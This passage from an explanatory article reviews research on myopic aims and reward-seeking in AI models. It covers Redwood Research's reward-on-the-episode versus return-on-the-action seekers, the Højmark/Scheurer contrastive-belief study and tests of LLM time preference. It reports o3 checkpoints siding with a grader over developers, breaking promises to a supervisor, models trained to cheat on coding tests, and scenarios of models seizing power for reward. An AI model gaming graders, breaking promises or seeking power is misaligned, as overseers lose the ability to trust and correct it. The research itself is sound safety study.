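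The button also shows why a short-sighted mind is hard to define. Any sequence of actions fits some aim that concerns only the present. For example, an agent that wants only to avoid pressing the button now is short-sighted, but it acts like one protecting its future reward. A useful definition therefore has to cover how the agent reasons about its copies and its place in time, as well as what it wants. *Open Problems with Myopia* sketches an agent that never cooperates with its copies, always thinks it knows who it is and never turns itself into another kind of agent. One commenter on the post doubts that developers can control a model's beliefs so precisely, and expects building such an agent to be about as hard as aligning it. Another points out that policy gradient training would discourage cooperation with copies, as it did in the two-day dilemma, provided that training includes similar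 choices.

### Reward for the episode or return for the action

A reward-seeking model may not try to increase reward over the whole episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a reward-on-the-episode seeker, which tries to increase the whole episode's reward, from a return-on-the-action seeker, which chooses each action to increase the return that will reinforce that action.

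When the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, as in most language model training, every action's return equals the reward for the episode. The two kinds of model then behave identically, so training can't favour either.

When γ = 1, a model that maximises the episode's total reward usually acts the same as one that maximises only the rewards still to come, even if rewards are spread over the episode, because its next action usually can't change the rewards it has already received. A test could distinguish the two if, on step 20, the model can tamper with the score it got on step 10. Raising that score increases the episode's total but not the return for the action on step 20, which counts only later rewards.

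A discount more often separates return-on-the-action seekers from reward-on-the-episode seekers. With γ = 0.9 per step, a return-on-the-action seeker prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 10 after 30 steps, while a model that wants the largest undiscounted total waits for the larger reward. Training can also separate them by giving each action its own approval, as MONA does. A return-on-the-action seeker then gains nothing from disabling a test that will matter 45 turns later, but a reward-on-the-episode seeker might still gain from it. According to Redwood Research, PPO may create smaller differences by accident, because it limits how strongly each action can affect the update.

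Redwood Research suggests that developers could deliberately use MONA to produce return-on-the-action seekers. For real tasks, developers would then set the approval to zero and tell the model they had done so, making each action's return equal to the final reward. The model would do long tasks as well as a reward-on-the-episode seeker would. It might be safer because it could hardly seize power with a single action, and coordinating a plot across separate actions might be harder. Redwood Research doesn't find the second reason very reassuring, and it finds the idea less plausible if an action is a single token.

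The risk from a model that wants reward for the episode depends on how long it believes the episode is, and the time limit in the training code affects this risk only by shaping that belief. Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward with the current one, which may not match a single transcript. If training scores a model's report on its own mistakes separately from the work, the report is its own episode. An agent that builds one training environment and then gets its score has little chance of disempowering anyone before the score arrives. An agent that regards its entire period of use as one episode has far more time, and taking control may become a realistic way to secure a high reward.

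Short-sighted aims may also change while people are using the model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that many models that try to score well will care little about events years away, because their performance in training depended on more immediate consequences. But one running copy might adopt a long-term aim, perhaps because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task or because it reflected on what reward means when nobody is scoring it. It could then spread the aim to other copies through shared memory. If one run in 100,000 adopted such an aim, a million runs would produce about ten cases. The argument is speculative, but if it is right, even accurate test results from before release could soon be out of date.

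### Measuring reward-seeking with contrasting beliefs

Much of this discussion depends on whether trained models pay attention to reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models behave differently when they hold different beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave the same when the grader gives high scores to what the developers want, so the study made the grader's criteria conflict with the developers' wishes.

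They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain way of writing code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them. If f is one way of writing code, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

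where rate_f is how often a copy's code has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. Other pairs of copies set the grader against users or against an invented European law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

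They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished.

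| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing (%) | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed a similar pattern.

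The method also detected the effect of training that had taught models to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues compared two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with versions that Redwood Research had trained in this way. On one style feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example that needed no special documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

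These results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which training gives models no particular interest in reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though this meant giving up the task. This resembles choosing reward over the task. But a model may also value keeping a promise for its own sake, and the documents drew attention to honesty.

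The study doesn't measure how far into the future the models' aims extend. A model would choose what the grader rewards whether it wanted reward for this episode, wanted a high return for its current action, or wanted reward now to protect a plan for the next century. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. Most of their tasks were also short, and the upward trend comes from a single training run.

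### Tests of patience

Other researchers have measured how language models weigh the present against the future, mostly by asking them about money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a standard questionnaire of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. Psychologists usually fit such answers with a formula in which a sum D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. At the human rate, a k of about 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. The models' k was below 0.005, which makes it worth at least $67.

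This apparent patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more steeply even when the prompt told them to focus on it.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years for an investor who would judge the result within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Their main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. They compared 30 models, and only leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. Some of those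 used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A model that can't apply a stated deadline to an investment may not have aims with a precise time limit either.

A model's advice about an investor's money is weak evidence of what it would do when its own score is at stake. An engineer could test this more directly by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues, which they expect to work for other traits too. The engineer would train one copy of a model to believe that a small sacrifice of reward now raises its score later, and another to believe that it doesn't, then compare how often each copy makes the sacrifice. Repeating this with the benefit just before the end of the episode, just after it and many episodes later would show how the model's willingness to make the sacrifice changes with the delay. If the model cares only about the episode, the difference between the copies should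 largely disappear once the benefit falls after the episode ends. If it discounts steadily with no such boundary, the difference should shrink gradually. The engineer would also need to vary how long the model believes the episode to be, because a difference that persists past the end of the episode in the training code may only mean that the model believes the episode ends later.
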